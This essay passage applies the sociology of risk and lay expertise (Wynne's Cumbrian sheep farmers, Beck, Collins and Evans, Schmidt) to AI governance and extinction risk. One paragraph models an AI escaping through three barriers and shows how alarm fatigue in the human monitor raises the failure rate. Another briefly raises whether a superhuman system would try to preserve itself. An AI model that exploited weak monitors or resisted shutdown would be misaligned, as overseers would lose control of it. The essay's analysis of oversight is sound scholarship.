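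According to Kusche, official talk of AI risk turns objections of principle into items that experts can measure and trade off. She found that the many ethical guidelines for AI cannot replace law because they cannot make anyone comply. Wynne's *Risk and environment as legitimatory discourses of technology* (2002) had similarly questioned the usual assumption that people who talk about risk are criticising technology. Kusche also describes a "spillover effect", in which estimates made without data gain credibility from estimates made with it. A 10% chance of extinction looks comparable to a 10% chance of burglary, but the extinction estimate is not based on any record of past extinctions.

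She did not expect protests about AI, but PauseAI was demonstrating within months of her chapter's publication in 2023. The chapter used a literature search from August 2020. The protests have been about dangers that nobody can put on a checklist, such as extinction, or about data centres in people's own towns. Bias in hiring software, which experts can measure, has mostly stayed with standards committees and lawyers. This division roughly fits her account.

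### What the sheep farmers knew

In early May 1986, rain washed radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. On June 20 the British government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there, at first for three weeks. Some farms remained under restrictions until 2012. The caesium kept entering the grass from the acid, peaty soil of the hills. Scientists had expected it to bind to the soil, as it does in clay.

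The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers, who could not detect caesium but knew a lot that the scientists did not. Officials suggested feeding the sheep straw, which the farmers said hill sheep would hardly touch. In one trial, scientists spread a mineral that binds caesium on plots of land and fenced sheep into them. The farmers warned that sheep used to open hillside would lose condition in a pen, and the scientists later abandoned the trial for much the same reason.

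The farmers also remembered the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale (later renamed Sellafield), which had contaminated the same area. Many thought the authorities had hidden the extent of the contamination. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), Wynne concluded that people's trust in scientific advice depends on their social relationships and identities. When an adviser confidently gives wrong advice about sheep, a farmer has reason to doubt the adviser's confidence about caesium.

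Wynne later charged Beck with understating knowledge like that of the Cumbrian farmers. In Beck's account, people tend to depend on official experts until counter-experts give them grounds for doubt, but the farmers had their own grounds. Beck was right that they needed someone with an instrument to tell them their lambs were radioactive. But he mostly credited the public with judgements about which dangers are worth accepting, while the farmers also had factual knowledge.

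Generalising from a striking case is risky. *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* notes that researchers have repeatedly reported cases in which local knowledge prevailed over expert accounts, and that such cases have become favourite subjects of study. We cannot use them to estimate how often local people are right, because a farmer who was wrong about caesium would have been a less interesting subject for an article.

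Collins and Evans, in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, re-examined the Cumbrian case and drew a narrower lesson. They distinguish people who can contribute to a technical field from people who know it well enough to talk with those who can. On this view the farmers were uncertified experts on sheep, so their success does not show that the public in general should settle technical questions. Collins and Evans say their approach calls for more public involvement in some cases and less in others. Wynne replied that they had not first asked who decides what a dispute is about. The scientists took the problem to be caesium from 1986, while many farmers thought it also included contamination from Sellafield going back to 1957.

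People who have already suffered from AI have knowledge much like the farmers'. A welfare claimant whose working hours change every week may know why a fraud-detection program keeps flagging people in her trade. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical health insurer that raises premiums for customers its software predicts will become ill. Independent agencies have certified the software, but a customer may still be right to distrust it. She can see, without knowing any computer science, that the insurer makes more money if the software overestimates her risk. Researchers quoted by TU Graz propose small, mixed "competency groups" to bring what affected people know into risk assessments, and the idea seems sound for harms of this kind.

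Extinction is different because nobody has experienced it. Familiarity with today's chatbots may even mislead people, since someone who has seen a model make a silly mistake can easily conclude that its successors will be harmless. What a user learns about an AI model may also be out of date within a year, whereas the hills of Cumbria change so slowly that what a farmer learned as a boy was still useful at sixty.

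But the farmers had no experience of Chernobyl's fallout either, and their knowledge of sheep still turned out to matter. Plenty of people know from their work how safeguards fail, and they can help correct a risk estimate without a theory of superintelligence. Suppose there are three barriers against a model's escape, and each fails independently once in 100 attempts. All three would then fail together once in a million attempts. But the last barrier is a person who reads alarms. If people who do this job say that they get hundreds of false alarms a shift and ignore about half of all alarms, the combined rate becomes one in 20,000, which is 50 times higher.

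Hospital nurses, air traffic controllers and bank compliance staff could all say something useful about such a barrier, but they have no comparable knowledge of whether a system far more capable than people would try to preserve itself. Collins and Evans's advice to involve the public less seems right for that question, but being able to answer it does not by itself entitle researchers to decide whether to build the system.

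### Whether politics or ethics can contain AI

Beck hoped that conflicts over risk would force institutions to change. Max Weber had compared modern society to an iron cage of bureaucratic rationality, and Beck thought awareness of risk was opening it. The sociologist Volker Schmidt, of the National University of Singapore, is much less hopeful. According to *Taming AI with morals?* (2025), a summary of his article by its publisher, KeAi, he argues that if the dangers leading experts see in advanced AI are real, there is little reason to think politics or ethics can contain them.

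Schmidt's conclusion is conditional, so he does not have to show that the dangers are real, but he does need several premises about governments, ethics and technology. One is that AI develops so fast that a law may be obsolete by the time it takes effect. The EU's AI Act gives this premise some support, since it took about five years to get from a first draft to enforceable rules for general-purpose models. But a duty to assess a model's risks still applies when a new model appears, and when a threshold measured in computing power goes out of date, the Act allows the Commission to adjust it without a new law.

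Schmidt also calls ethics a weak constraint because moral norms vary between traditions, can justify opposite courses of action, and have no reliable enforcement. This is true of ethics by itself, and Kusche makes a similar complaint about voluntary guidelines. But moral objections often come before enforceable laws. Campaigners called the slave trade wrong for decades before the British navy began stopping slave ships.

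Beck's view of the state comes from systems theory, the school to which Luhmann belonged. On this view politics, business and law each follow their own logic, so no government can steer society as a whole. But a government can inspect a data centre without doing that, and it can also use the logic of business. Beck observed that insurers have a "natural coalition" with potential victims, because they have to pay if they ignore a warning that proves correct. He mentions the troubles of Lloyd's of London, where asbestos claims contributed to enormous losses. If the law required AI developers to insure against damage by their models, a careless company would pay higher premiums whatever its managers thought about ethics. This would work for break-ins and similar accidents but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

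Schmidt's best premise is that effective rules would need global agreement, which is unlikely while states compete. Beck's counterexample was SARS, a lung disease that spread from China in 2002 and 2003. The Chinese government played it down at first. By Beck's account, it gave way once its secrecy had alarmed the whole world, and doctors and officials then worked together across borders. He thought the episode showed that states regain power over a danger by giving up some of their independence.

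SARS is an imperfect comparison for AI because no country wanted SARS. A government that honestly reports an outbreak loses some trade, but a government that halts an AI project may fear giving a rival a lasting military advantage. However, a global agreement may not be needed at first. Only a few countries host the training of frontier models, so an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of that training.

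How long that would be enough depends on Schmidt's remaining premise, that AI systems are getting cheaper, can be copied, and increasingly run on ordinary devices. This is true of finished models but not of training frontier models, so governments have a better chance of controlling a dangerous model before its release than after.

SARS also shows how controlling a risk late might reduce people's freedom. Beck quotes the anthropologist Aihwa Ong, who observed that people in Asia criticised their governments during the outbreak for inefficiency but not for restricting civil rights. He warned that a society concentrating on one catastrophe could overlook the loss of its freedom. In the case of AI, inspectors could check the largest data centres without troubling anyone else, but if a system able to cause a catastrophe could run on a laptop, a government would have to watch what people did with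 their laptops.
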